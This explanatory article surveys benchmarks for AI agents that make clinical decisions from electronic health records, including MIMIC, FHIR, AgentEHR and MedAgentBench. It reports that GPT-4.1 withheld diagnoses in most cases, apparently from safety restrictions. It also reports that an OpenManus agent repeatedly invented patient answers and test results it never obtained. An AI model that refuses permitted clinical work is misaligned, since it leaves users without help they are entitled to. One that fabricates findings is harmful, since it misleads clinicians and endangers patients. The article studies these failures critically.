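# Benchmarks for AI agents that make diagnosis and treatment decisions from electronic health records

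## What is in an electronic health record, and how does an agent read it?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. Part of it is coded tables of test results, drugs, diagnoses and procedures. The rest is free text, such as radiologists' reports. Researchers use these files to test AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop. The model requests something from the record, reads what comes back and decides what to request next, until it gives an answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests. Each case gives the agent one patient's record and a task, such as naming the patient's diagnoses or choosing which drugs to order. A scoring rule then compares the result with a reference answer, which the benchmark counts as correct.

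Hospital staff wrote these records to treat patients, inform colleagues and send bills, not to test AI agents. Those purposes determine what is in the file and when it was added.

### What one hospital stay leaves behind

A well-documented example is MIMIC-IV, a research copy of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes it table by table. Other hospitals arrange their tables differently, but their records have much the same parts.

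Laboratory results arrive throughout the stay. A row in MIMIC's *labevents* table holds the test, the value, the unit, the normal range and a flag for abnormal results. It also records when the result became available to the people treating the patient and, usually, when staff took the sample. The gap between these times matters to any benchmark that cuts off the record at a given moment, since a doctor at nine o'clock could not have known the potassium level in blood drawn at nine. Bacterial cultures take longer. The laboratory reports interim findings, but the research copy keeps only the final reading, and the stored time is that of the last known update, according to MIMIC's guide.

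Drug records are spread across several tables. One holds the doctor's order and another the pharmacy's details of the compound. A third records what the patient received, which nurses log by scanning the barcodes on the wristband and the drug as they give it. The Boston hospital introduced this scanning between 2014 and 2016, so many earlier stays have an order but no scan to confirm that the drug was given. Orders for X-rays, consultations and meals go into a separate table that gives the time but little detail. If the patient enters intensive care, a bedside system also logs vital signs, infusions, fluid output and support such as mechanical ventilation.

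The discharge summary, written at the end of the stay, records why the patient came in, what happened, and what the final diagnoses were, for whoever treats the patient next. Trained coders then read the signed notes and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) so that the hospital can bill for the stay. In the tenth edition, for example, E87.5 stands for hyperkalemia, an excess of potassium in the blood. A stay can have up to 39 diagnosis codes, and their order is only a rough guide to importance. The guide to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* table gives the example of sepsis, where billing rules require the infectious agent to be listed first and sepsis second. Coders also make mistakes, and both the codes and the summary are written after the decisions that an agent has to make in a benchmark.

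Procedures get ICD codes too. According to its guide, MIMIC's *procedures_icd* table covers only procedures the hospital billed, so it omits any that the physician billed separately.

Drug records need one more code because hospitals identify drugs by product, and two brands of the same medicine have different numbers. The Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system groups drugs by the organ they act on, their purpose and their chemistry. Spironolactone, a diuretic that makes the body hold on to potassium, has the code C03DA01, where C stands for the cardiovascular system and C03 for diuretics. *AGENTEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on MIMIC, uses ATC to reduce more than a million raw drug items to 1,813 groups, and a public grouping scheme to reduce 109,775 raw diagnosis codes to 283 categories. An agent in this benchmark therefore has to find the right category,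 which is much easier than finding the exact billing code.

### MIMIC, STARR and FHIR

MIMIC is popular in large part because anyone who completes a course in research with human participants and signs a data use agreement can obtain it. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents the October 2024 release, which covers 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospitalizations and 94,458 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2022. An older version, MIMIC-III, covers over 40,000 patients and is still in use. To protect privacy, the curators replaced names with underscores and moved each patient's dates by a fixed amount into the years 2100 to 2200. This preserves the intervals within one patient's history but not those between patients, so two people admitted in "2130" may have entered the hospital years apart.

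MIMIC has two limits that affect everything built from it. First, it covers a single hospital, and only patients who came through the emergency department or an intensive care unit. Second, its note module contains only discharge summaries and radiology reports. It lacks the daily progress notes in which a medical team records its changing view of the patient, so the team's reasoning is preserved mostly as it was written down at the end.

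The other main source is the Stanford Research Repository, or STARR. *Compliant Self Service Access to Secondary Use Clinical Data at Stanford Medicine* (Weber, Pallas and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a system launched in 2008. STARR merges records from Stanford's adult and children's hospitals, which both now use Epic software, and takes in new data daily. One version covered around four million patients by 2024, according to *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction* (2024). STARR has much more text than MIMIC. In *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine*, Datta, Posada and colleagues (2020) counted about 100 million notes containing 33 billion words. Stanford shifts dates by at most 30 days in either direction, which keeps the season roughly right. It makes the data available to its own researchers, under privacy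 rules, so outsiders see STARR records only when a Stanford team releases some. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is one such release. Its 100 tasks use STARR records with further changes to dates, demographics and some clinical values.

Some benchmarks give the agent a database to query, while others give it access through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard through which software reads and writes health records. *What Is FHIR?* (2019), a US government fact sheet, stresses that the standard governs how systems exchange information, regardless of how each one stores it. HL7, the organization that maintains FHIR, calls the standard's building blocks "resources". In PhysicianBench, a laboratory result or vital sign is an Observation, an entry on the patient's list of known problems is a Condition, a drug order is a MedicationRequest and a note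 is a DocumentReference. Because the large commercial vendors support FHIR, an agent tested through it uses much the same interface as it would in a hospital.

### Why raw records are hard to use

The raw record is the record as stored, before anyone has summarized it. Its most obvious difficulty is its size. In the part of AgentEHR that covers common conditions, a diagnosis case contains 3,041 records on average, spread over 24 tables and about a year of history. The cases from MIMIC-III span only nine days but still hold about a thousand records each. They therefore contain well over a hundred records per day, compared with about eight in the common-conditions cases, and Liao and colleagues attribute the greater difficulty of the MIMIC-III cases to this density.

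Many of the rows repeat each other. The Boston hospital's main system automatically copies laboratory results into the intensive care system, so the same measurement can exist in both. The copies sometimes differ, and for MIMIC-III the MIMIC guide recommends trusting the laboratory table when they do. Drug administration records also contain repetition. If a nurse gives 200 mg as two 100 mg tablets, the detailed table stores one row for the whole dose and one for each tablet scanned, so an agent that counts rows will count three doses instead of one.

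Times are often approximate or missing. The table of diagnosis codes has no time column, and procedures have a date but no hour. To put everything in sequence, Liao and colleagues had to invent times, placing diagnoses one minute before discharge and procedures one second before midnight. In their timeline, an operation performed at eight in the morning comes after everything else that happened that day. Links between tables can also be missing. According to MIMIC's guide to laboratory results, about 59.3 million results fall within a hospital stay by date, but only 58.1 million of them carry that stay's number. An agent that searches by stay number will miss the other 1.2 million, or 2%.

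Health records also have gaps. In the 2020 version of Stanford's data, over 90% of patients had notes and about 75% had laboratory information, but only a little over 40% had drug information. An empty drug list may therefore mean that the patient takes no drugs or that nobody entered them. Events outside the hospital are especially likely to be missing. *A study linking patient EHR data to external death data at Stanford* (2022) counted about 200,000 patients marked as dead, but the hospitals' own records had supplied only about 53,000 of those deaths. MIMIC's curators chose not to clean the data, so that it would reflect real hospital records, and they warn of implausible values.

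Even when a fact is in the record, an agent may need two or three lookups to find it. Laboratory rows identify tests by number, and the names are in another table. Liao and colleagues reproduce a run in which the agent never looked up the names and tried one number after another, collecting thousands of characters of irrelevant results. Other facts exist only in prose. In one of their cases, the spread of a cancer to the liver appears in a CT report, while the low platelet count is in the laboratory table and the patient's thyroid hormone is in the list of prescriptions. Clinicians also paste passages from old notes into new ones, so a statement that was true last year can reappear under today's date.

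### The agent loop

Liao and colleagues give a compact description of how an agent works through all this. A case consists of a patient, a point in time and an instruction. At each step the agent chooses an action, based on the case and on the history of everything it has done and seen so far. The database returns an observation. In symbols, with *H* for the history, *a* for the action and *o* for the observation at step *i*:

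*Hᵢ* = *Hᵢ₋₁* ∪ {(*aᵢ*, *oᵢ*)}

The action and its result are added to the history, and the agent chooses its next action. Each such request is a tool call. AgentEHR's tools can list the tables, find records by time, keyword or value, run a database query, search medical textbooks, and look up the official names of possible answers. A tool called "finish" submits the answer and ends the case.

Suppose a 71-year-old woman on the second day of a hospital stay complains of weakness, and an agent is asked to name the diagnoses that fit her current condition. The agent first lists the tables and finds one for laboratory results and one for prescriptions. It looks up the identifying number for potassium and requests the latest value, which is 6.2 mmol per liter. This is above the upper limit of 5.1 and possibly dangerous. The agent then checks the prescriptions and finds spironolactone and lisinopril,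 a blood pressure drug. These are a likely cause, since both raise potassium and together they can raise it a lot. The agent searches the list of permitted answers for "hyperkalemia", gets back the broader category "Fluid and electrolyte disorders", and submits that.

An agent that skips the last lookup and answers in its own words can fail the case even if its medical reasoning is sound. The drug check doesn't affect the score here, because an agent that stopped at the potassium result would submit the same category. But only an agent that reads the drug list finds out what to do for the patient.

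A real case takes longer. AgentEHR stops the agent after 100 turns and limits its working text to 64,000 tokens (words or word fragments), so an agent that retrieves whole tables soon runs out of room. PhysicianBench tasks need 27 tool calls on average, and some of the benchmark's 14 tools can write to the record. After finding the high potassium, an agent could order a repeat test, and a grading program could then check for that order in the test copy of the record.

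### Precision, recall and F1

Most patients have more than one diagnosis, and AgentEHR's common-conditions cases average about 12, so the score has to compare the agent's list of diagnoses with the reference list. For example, the reference list might contain 12 diagnoses and the agent might propose 10, 5 of which are on the reference list.

Precision is the share of the agent's items that are correct: 5/10 = 0.50.

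Recall is the share of the correct items that the agent found: 5/12 = 0.42.

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower figure:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 0.45

F1 combines precision and recall because either is easy to inflate alone. An agent that submitted all 283 diagnosis categories for this patient would have a perfect recall of 1, but its precision would be 0.04 and its F1 only 0.08. An agent that submitted only one diagnosis, and got it right, would have perfect precision but an F1 of 0.15. To score well, an agent has to submit a list that is about the right length and mostly correct.

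All items count the same in this calculation. The reference answer for the cancer patient mentioned above includes "Secondary malignancies", which is the spread of the cancer, and "Other aftercare". Leaving out either one lowers the agent's recall by the same amount.

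## How do these benchmarks differ from answering questions about a patient's record?

Most earlier tests built on hospital records measure whether a model can look something up. Benchmarks for medical decisions may also require the model to work out an answer that the record does not contain and to choose what to look at when the question gives no hint. A single score often mixes these abilities, so it helps to separate them before comparing results.

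Take again the 71-year-old woman with weakness and a high potassium level.

*Retrieval* means finding a fact that is in the record. For example, the answer to "What was her latest potassium level?" is in one row of the laboratory table, and anyone can check it against that row.

*Inference* means reaching a conclusion that is not in the record. An example is "Her potassium is 6.2 and she takes spironolactone and lisinopril. Which drugs should her doctor stop?" The question supplies the facts, but the model has to know what the drugs do and how dangerous that potassium level is. The record may show what her doctor did next, but that decision may not have been correct.

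*Information seeking* means choosing which parts of the record to read, or which tests to request, before deciding. Weakness has many causes, and the question "She feels weak. What is wrong with her?" doesn't mention potassium or drugs. An agent that starts with her blood count might find mild anemia and stop there.

In information seeking, the agent has to decide what information is worth finding, whereas a retrieval question specifies it. Retrieval can also take several tool calls, because the agent may not know which table holds the potassium results, for example.

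### Turning questions into database queries

Hospital databases accept requests in SQL (Structured Query Language), which few doctors can write, so researchers tried to translate ordinary questions into SQL automatically. *Text-to-SQL Generation for Question Answering on Electronic Medical Records* (Wang, Shi and Reddy, 2019) introduced MIMICSQL, a set of 10,000 questions paired with queries over five tables from MIMIC-III. A program generated the questions from templates. Eight freelancers with medical knowledge then removed unrealistic ones, such as a question about married newborns, and reworded the rest.

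Wang and colleagues checked the model's queries in two ways. Execution accuracy is the share of queries that return the correct answer when run on the database, and logic form accuracy is the share that match the reference query exactly. A faulty query can count as correct under execution accuracy if it happens to return the right answer. For example, if the question is how many patients with diabetes are under 40, a query that counts those under 39 returns the right number when no patient with diabetes is 39. Exact matching would reject that query, but it would also reject a correct one that lists the diabetes and age criteria in a different order from the reference. On naturally worded questions, the best model scored 65.4% on execution accuracy and 55.6% on logic form accuracy.

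For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked 222 staff at a South Korean university hospital, including doctors, nurses and insurance reviewers, what they wanted to know, and turned the replies into 230 question templates. They filled in the templates with data from MIMIC-III and eICU, a database of intensive care stays at many hospitals, to make about 24,000 questions. Some concern one patient, such as when a drug was first prescribed, and others concern groups, such as which diagnoses have the lowest four-year survival. Nearly all the questions involve time (93% of the queries use at least one time column).

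In the poll for EHRSQL, Lee and colleagues asked staff to avoid questions that need outside knowledge or that ask for the reasons behind a clinical decision. Some staff asked such questions anyway, and the researchers kept them as "unanswerable" questions, which a reliable system should decline. One of them asks which medication "should not be administered" during an X-ray examination of the leg arteries. In a benchmark for treatment decisions, the system would be expected to answer that question.

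EHRSQL's scoring runs each query and compares the result with the reference answer. Answering an unanswerable question lowers precision, and refusing an answerable one lowers recall. T5, a small model by current standards, had a precision of 64% on the MIMIC-III test questions when it answered everything. Having it decline the queries it was least certain of raised precision to 89% and lowered recall only from 95% to 91%. However, the researchers set the cutoff using the known share of unanswerable questions, which no hospital would know. The *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024) describes a later competition that moved the questions to MIMIC-IV and added more unanswerable ones.

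*EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single query with a loop. The agent writes Python code to search the tables, and the computer runs it and returns a result or an error message. After an error, a language model proposes the likely cause and the agent rewrites the code. The agent also saves code that worked on earlier questions and consults the examples most similar to the new question. It needed four worked examples to start with, whereas older translation systems needed more than 10,000 training samples.

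Shi and colleagues' agent improved the success rate by up to 29.6% over the strongest competing method. Code also helped among the competing methods. On the MIMIC-III questions, the best method that reasoned only in words succeeded 19% of the time, while one that wrote and debugged code succeeded 39% of the time. The latter's success rate fell from 50% on the easiest questions to 28% on the hardest. Shi and colleagues' system works much like a current agent, but they tested it on retrieval and arithmetic.

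### Finding facts through FHIR

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) adapts questions from the 2024 competition to FHIR. Each of its 2,931 questions concerns one patient in a public sample of MIMIC-IV. It also lists the FHIR resources that contain each answer, so evaluators can tell whether an agent failed to find the data or found it and misread it.

Answering a question requires searching a large record. A patient has about 9,000 resources on average, and the full record is about 3 million tokens long, far more than the 32,000 the researchers allowed. Four in five questions depend on no more than two resources, but a few depend on more than 2,000.

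The researchers compared several agent designs using OpenAI's o4-mini. Agents that could make only one request to the record answered between 22% and 33% of questions correctly. An agent that could make repeated requests found 71% of the relevant resources, compared with 58% for a single request with the same tool, but answered only 20% of questions correctly. When the researchers also let it write code to process what it had retrieved, its score rose to 50%. The other three models they tried scored between 44% and 47% with the best design.

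The worked examples show that an agent can fail even when it has the medical knowledge it needs. One question asked how many times a patient had output from an ostomy, a surgical opening that drains waste, since a given date. The agent answered 0 because it searched only the Procedure resources, while the hospital stores these measurements as Observations. The right answer was 68. In another case, the agent searched for breathing rate under the international code, but the hospital used its own code. A third agent retrieved the right prescriptions but missed famotidine, because each prescription pointed to a separate resource containing the drug's name.

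About 24% of the questions have an empty answer because the patient never had the test or drug. Hospital staff do ask such questions, but an agent can get them right by failing to find anything. The single-request agent that wrote its own FHIR queries answered 41% of the empty questions correctly and under 2% of those that depend on Observations, the largest group. Roughly 10 of its 25 percentage points therefore came from empty questions. *PatientFlowSynth* (November 2026), which tested FHIR agents on matched patient charts, reports a related problem. Guidance raised the agents' strict success rate but made them agree less often with the label "insufficient evidence". The study concludes that failed retrieval can hide errors of interpretation, although the effects varied between models.

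The 50% score on FHIR-AgentBench comes from 2025 models. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) still used it as the baseline in May 2026. That study trained an agent on the benchmark by rewarding successful runs, and found that the agent learned the server's structure and conventions through practice. This would help with errors like the breathing-rate one, but an agent that has learned one hospital's codes may have to learn new ones at the next.

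### Carrying out short tasks in the record

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can place orders as well as answer questions. Two internal medicine physicians wrote 300 tasks in 10 categories, including finding a test result, recording a blood pressure, ordering a test and referring a patient to a surgeon. The tasks use the profiles of 100 Stanford patients, which contain about 785,000 records in total. Half of the tasks only require the agent to read the record, and the other half can require it to write to the record too.

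Most of the tasks are short. The published success rates imply that 90 take one step, 120 take two and 90 take three or more. The physicians chose common chores that a clinician might hand to a computer, and the instructions supply much of what the agent would otherwise have to find or decide. For example, one type of task asks the agent to check a patient's potassium and order a supplement if it is too low. The instructions give the codes for the test and the drug, along with the dosing rule, which is 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 below a threshold of 3.5. If the level is 3.2, the agent should order 30 milliequivalents. The agent has to find the level and calculate the dose, but a doctor has already decided when to treat and with what. It has nine functions to choose from and at most eight rounds to finish.

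To grade an answer to a question, a program compares it with the reference answer. To grade an order, the program applies hand-written rules to its contents, such as the drug code and dose. The order never reaches the test server. The software tells the agent that the order succeeded and saves the conversation for grading. Each agent gets one attempt per task.

The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of the tasks. It succeeded at every one-step task, 82% of the two-step tasks and 23% of the longer ones. Some failures by other models had little to do with medicine. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid requests in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped a request in formatting that the software did not accept. A model could also fail a task by replying "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" when the grader accepted only the number.

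Newer scores are close to the maximum. *Cura 1T* (2026), a July paper on a healthcare model, reports 94.0% for that model and 93.7% for the best general model in its comparison. These models called the functions through their built-in tool interface, without the strict text format of the 2025 tests, so the gain is not all due to better models. Cura's developers also trained it on synthetic examples of the same kinds of orders. Before this training, it often identified the right action but sent an order with a missing field or a wrong code. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, cites a paper on a second version of MedAgentBench in which GPT-4.1's score rose from 91.0% to 98.0% when the researchers gave it a memory. According to *GRASP* (2026), a study of agents that improve their own skills, the second version adds safety rules, multi-step decisions and orders that depend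 on each other.

Models that score high on short tasks score lower on the much longer tasks in PhysicianBench. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 46.3% of attempts on that benchmark.

### Testing decisions without an agent

A benchmark can test medical decisions without giving the model access to the record. For *EHRBench*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2026) generated 960,067 questions from hospital records and wrote the relevant facts into each one. They criticize earlier record-based benchmarks for asking what treatment a patient received rather than the harder question of what a doctor should prescribe for a given diagnosis.

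EHRBench covers three kinds of decision:

- **Diagnosis:** which other condition is the patient likely to have? For someone with type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney damage, the answer might be chronic kidney disease.
- **Treatment:** which treatment does the patient need? For someone with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, it might be a drug that prevents clotting.
- **Prognosis:** which condition is likely to appear at the next hospital visit? For someone with high blood pressure and high cholesterol, it might be a stroke.

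Xie and colleagues automated the writing of nearly a million questions because a team of doctors could not have written that many. A language model reads the coded events of a hospital visit and picks out a medical relationship, such as a patient receiving insulin for high blood sugar. The software then looks for that relationship in a medical knowledge base and retrieves the supporting evidence. The language model proposes wrong answers, and a filter removes any that might also be right. In the insulin example, the wrong answers are magnesium sulfate, ceftriaxone (an antibiotic) and furosemide (a diuretic). A program then turns the result into one or more questions.

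The check against a knowledge base guards against invented relationships, but it also makes the questions easier. It favors well-known pairs such as insulin and high blood sugar, and the filter removes the plausible alternatives that make real prescribing difficult. A doctor treating the same patient would also have to consider kidney function, other drugs and whether the blood sugar needs treatment at all. EHRBench tests inference on a very large scale, but most of its questions involve only one relationship.

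In *EHRStruct*, Yang, Zhao and Shen compared 20 models on retrieval and inference, supplying the relevant table rows in each case. The models did better on tasks that depend only on the data, such as looking up or adding values, than on those that also require medical knowledge. In matching patients' data to clinical codes, general models typically scored between 50% and 60% on a measure for which guessing gives 50%. Many did even worse on diagnosis and treatment. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues scored the two groups of tasks on different scales. The newest models they tested were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

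### What information seeking adds

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) turns questions from US medical licensing exams into consultations. An exam question gives the symptoms, history and test results in one paragraph. Here, the model under test plays the doctor, starts with little more than its objective, and has 20 turns to reach a diagnosis. A second model plays the patient and answers questions about symptoms and history. A third supplies examination and test results on request, and a fourth, called an LLM judge, grades the final diagnosis against the reference answer.

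When models had to diagnose simulated patients instead of answering exam questions, their accuracy fell, in the worst cases to below a tenth of their exam scores. Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well a model did in consultation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 62.1% accuracy. Among the general models, GPT-4 came next with 51.6%, while Llama 2 managed 4.5%. These models are from 2023 and 2024, although the paper appeared in April 2026.

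Schmidgall and colleagues also found that GPT-4 uncovered an average of 67% of the facts in the original exam question. It uncovered 72% when its diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference too small to explain most of the errors. The number of turns mattered more. When the researchers cut it from 20 to 10, accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, partly because the model ran out of turns before giving a diagnosis. But with 30 turns, accuracy was only 43%, possibly because the longer conversation was harder to process.

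The consultation requires the doctor to seek information and also to name the disease unaided, whereas the exam offers a choice of answers. *ObGynLongBench* (September 2026), built from Chinese obstetrics and gynecology records from a single center, gives a cleaner comparison because it uses multiple-choice questions throughout. Models did well when they received the relevant evidence directly. They did worse when they received the record of a whole visit or the patient's full history, and the gap grew as the evidence became longer and more complex. Of the ways to give models access to the record, letting an agent search it worked best.

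A model can also do badly in consultation by never reaching a conclusion. Liu, Carrero and colleagues tested newer models on AgentClinic in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026). GPT-4.1, which scored above 90% on MedAgentBench, got 1.4% of the exam-based cases right. On a separate set of cases with medical images, it gave no diagnosis more than 90% of the time. The researchers attribute its poor performance to safety restrictions, so its score is a poor measure of how much medicine it knows.

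The main question was whether a more elaborate agent would do better than a model alone. The agent was OpenManus, an open-source system that can browse the web, run code and edit files, with Meta's Llama 4 as the underlying model. Llama 4 alone diagnosed 51.4% of the exam-based cases correctly. The original OpenManus scored 48.1%, and a version given medical instructions and encouraged to use its tools scored 60.3%. With 214 cases, that improvement over Llama 4 was not statistically significant. The best version also used nearly 12 times as many tokens and took about twice as long.

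The original OpenManus also tended to make up information it was supposed to gather. It sometimes asked the patient a question and then assumed the reply, or reasoned from test results it had never requested. The researchers counted 728 such fabrications in 208 of the 214 cases. Better instructions and a filter reduced the problem, but even the best version treated a fabrication as fact in 77 cases. Diagnoses were about as accurate in these cases as in the others, so a score based only on the final diagnosis would not reveal the problem.

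AgentClinic tests how an agent seeks information in conversation, with the facts already sorted between the simulated patient and the test results. This is true even of its 200 cases from MIMIC-IV, which the developers rewrote in the format of a clinical exam and on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.9%. Benchmarks such as AgentEHR and PhysicianBench instead require an agent to search the stored record itself. The table compares them with the other benchmarks.

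| Benchmark | Data source | Information seeking | Type of decision | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICSQL | MIMIC-III, five tables | None | None: retrieval | Query result and exact match |
| EHRSQL | MIMIC-III and eICU | None | None: retrieval, or refusal to answer | Query result, with refusals counted |
| FHIR-AgentBench | MIMIC-IV sample, through FHIR | Limited: the question names the fact to find | None: retrieval | LLM judge, plus a check of the resources retrieved |
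| MedAgentBench | STARR, through FHIR | Limited: the instructions say what to check | Simple orders under stated rules | Answer match and rules for the contents of orders |
| EHRBench | Coded hospital records, including MIMIC | None: the question supplies the facts | Diagnosis, treatment, prognosis | Reference answer checked against a knowledge base |
| AgentClinic | Exam questions, MIMIC-IV and journal cases | Yes, by questioning a simulated patient and requesting tests | Diagnosis | LLM judge |
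| AgentEHR | MIMIC | Yes, in the raw record | Diagnosis and treatment | F1 against a reference list |
| PhysicianBench | STARR, through FHIR | Yes, in the record and its notes | Specialist consultations, including orders | Separately graded steps |

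## How is a benchmark built from a raw hospital database?

A hospital database has no questions or answer key, so researchers building a benchmark from one have to choose when the agent must answer, hide what happened afterwards, and decide which entries count as correct. AgentEHR (Liao et al., January 2026) shows how much these choices affect what a score means.

### One file per patient

For each patient, the researchers collected all the records in MIMIC-IV's tables, sorted them by time and saved them as a single-file database that the agent can query. Two other databases are shared across patients. One matches codes to names, and the other lists the answers that the scoring program accepts for each task, such as the 231 categories to which the researchers reduced 85,257 procedure codes.

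Liao and colleagues then removed information that would reveal later events to the agent. MIMIC's admissions table has one row for each stay, and some of its columns describe how the stay ended. An agent that read this row on the second day could learn that the patient would die on the ninth, so the team deleted the discharge time, time of death, discharge destination and in-hospital death marker. They also deleted similar columns from the intensive care and emergency tables, including length of stay, and masked pharmacy entries that gave clues about later events.

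Doctors know a patient's main complaint and social history on arrival, but MIMIC stores them in the discharge summary, so the researchers moved these passages to the time of admission. They left out patients who had no usable summary.

### Six tasks

The benchmark has six tasks. This table describes the set of common cases, which contains 3,248 of the benchmark's nearly 9,800 cases.

| Task | Cases | Possible answers | Correct answers per case (average) |
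|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 528 | 283 | 12.0 |
| Laboratory tests | 589 | 1,170 | 30.3 |
| Microbiology tests | 549 | 171 | 5.6 |
| Prescriptions | 515 | 1,813 | 7.7 |
| Procedures | 529 | 231 | 2.5 |
| Transfers to another care unit | 538 | 38 | 1.0 |

For every task, a program finds an event in the record, such as a set of prescriptions, and sets the question one minute before it. The program hides everything with a later timestamp and uses the hospital's entries for the event as the reference answer. If a doctor ordered drugs at 10:30, the agent sees the record up to 10:29 and has to name the groups those drugs belong to. The score is the F1 between the agent's list and the hospital's.

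The agent has 19 tools. It can search the record, medical textbooks, PubMed, Wikipedia and the clinical reference StatPearls. Three tools look up the official names of possible answers by keyword, similar spelling or similar meaning.

An agent can lose points because of the search by meaning even when it has identified the patient's disease correctly. The cancer patient described earlier, whose disease had spread to the liver, had a tumor of the ampulla, where the bile duct enters the intestine. The agent searched for "ampullary carcinoma", the tool suggested "Cancer of pancreas", and the agent submitted that. The reference answer was "Cancer of other GI organs; peritoneum".

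The wording of a task can also limit the score. Each transfer case has exactly one correct care unit, yet the instructions say that the answer "must contain multiple plausible care units". An agent that follows them can't get an F1 above 0.67, because even if it lists only two units and one is correct, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.5. If it lists five, its F1 is at most 0.33.

### Common and rare cases

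Cases drawn at random from a hospital would mostly involve the same few conditions. To get more variety, Liao and colleagues gave each possible case a weight, based on how often each of its *n* correct answers occurs in the data for that task:

weight = (1/*n*) × Σ 1/count(*y*)

Here count(*y*) is the number of times answer *y* occurs. If a patient has two diagnoses that occur 10,000 and 5,000 times, the case's weight is the average of 1/10,000 and 1/5,000, or 0.00015. If the second diagnosis occurred only 20 times, the weight would be about 0.025, more than 150 times as high. Cases with a weight above the average went into the rare pool and the others into the common pool. The researchers then drew 600 cases per task from each pool, favoring those with higher weights, and dropped any that lacked an admission record. That left 528 diagnosis cases from the common pool.

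"Rare" therefore refers to how often an answer appears in this hospital's data, so a rare case may not involve a rare disease. Because the weight is an average, a patient with one unusual diagnosis and fifteen ordinary ones may still count as common. This probably helps explain why the rare diagnosis cases have only 6 correct answers on average, compared with 12 for the common ones. The common set isn't a typical sample of patients either, because the sampling favored unusual answers within each pool. An agent's average score could be quite different on the next 500 people admitted to the same hospital.

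The researchers drew a third set of cases at random from MIMIC-III. They describe MIMIC-III as having about 1,000 patients, although the full dataset has more than 40,000.

### The timing of the diagnosis task

In a common diagnosis case, the agent has to search an average of about 3,041 records covering 371 days. The task is much easier, however, because the question comes at the very end of the hospital stay.

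Liao and colleagues dated the diagnosis codes one minute before discharge, and the question comes one minute before that. For the cancer patient, the timeline looks like this:

- **April 1:** The patient comes to the hospital with abdominal pain, weight loss and constipation. A CT scan shows a growing tumor, spread to the liver and a blood clot in a large vein.
- **April 3 and 4:** Blood tests show anemia and a low platelet count. Doctors stop an infusion of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting.
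- **April 7, 16:53:** The agent has to name the diagnoses.
- **April 7, 16:54:** The diagnosis codes appear in the record.
- **April 7, 16:55:** The patient leaves the hospital.

By 16:53 the medical team had finished its work, and the agent could see six days of test results and scans and the treatments the doctors had chosen. The patient's drugs alone suggest several diagnoses: levothyroxine treats an underactive thyroid, citalopram treats depression, and diltiazem and digoxin can control an irregular heartbeat. Someone had already made these diagnoses, and the agent had to recognize them and find the right categories.

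In this case the agent could even read the discharge summary. It searched for summaries dated between midnight and 16:53 on April 7 and found one for the current stay. The summary named the cancer and its spread, the clot, anemia, an underactive thyroid, an irregular heartbeat and depression. All ten categories the agent submitted correspond to something in that summary. Seven matched the 13 categories in the reference answer, giving a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.61. "Deficiency and other anemia" counted as wrong, although the summary listed chronic anemia, so the score also depends on whether the hospital's codes are complete.

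One run can't show how often agents had this kind of help. The printed version also shows a discharge date in the admissions table, although the researchers say they deleted it from there. A language model condensed the results for publication and may have taken the date from elsewhere. *AgentEHR*'s dating rule also gives diagnosis codes from an emergency visit a time one minute before the patient left the emergency department. If the patient was then admitted to a ward, those codes would still be visible when the agent has to name the diagnoses for the whole stay.

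The diagnosis task is therefore closer to the work of a hospital coder, who reads a finished record, than to a doctor's work with a new patient. A doctor in the emergency department on April 1 knew about the pain, the weight loss and the earlier cancer treatment, and had to decide which scan to order and how urgently. A high score on this task would be good evidence that an agent could draft billing codes or update a patient's problem list, but much weaker evidence that it could diagnose someone who has just arrived.

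*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review of 92 MIMIC-based studies that predicted outcomes of a hospital stay, 37 of which used diagnosis codes as input even though the hospital finalized them only after discharge. AgentEHR's developers avoided that mistake by hiding the codes for the stay. The rest of the record can also contain hindsight, as *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) describes for cases rewritten from discharge summaries.

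The procedure task has a similar problem. The researchers timestamped procedures at 23:59:59, so the agent gets the question a minute earlier, at 23:58:59. If the operation was in the morning, the agent can already see many hours of later records, such as painkillers and follow-up X-rays. Laboratory tests and prescriptions have real times, so those tasks come closer to testing the agent on a decision that nobody has made yet.

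### What agents scored

Liao and colleagues tested five models from 2025. The table compares a plain agent, which uses the basic loop of tool calls and results, with RetroSum, the researchers' own method. For the RetroSum scores shown, the agent could also consult lessons from solved cases.

| Model | Plain agent: average | RetroSum: average | RetroSum: diagnoses | RetroSum: prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
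| Qwen3-30B | 0.159 | 0.212 | 0.251 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.180 | 0.243 | 0.315 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3-235B (compressed) | 0.154 | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.135 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.413 | 0.154 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.473 | 0.186 |

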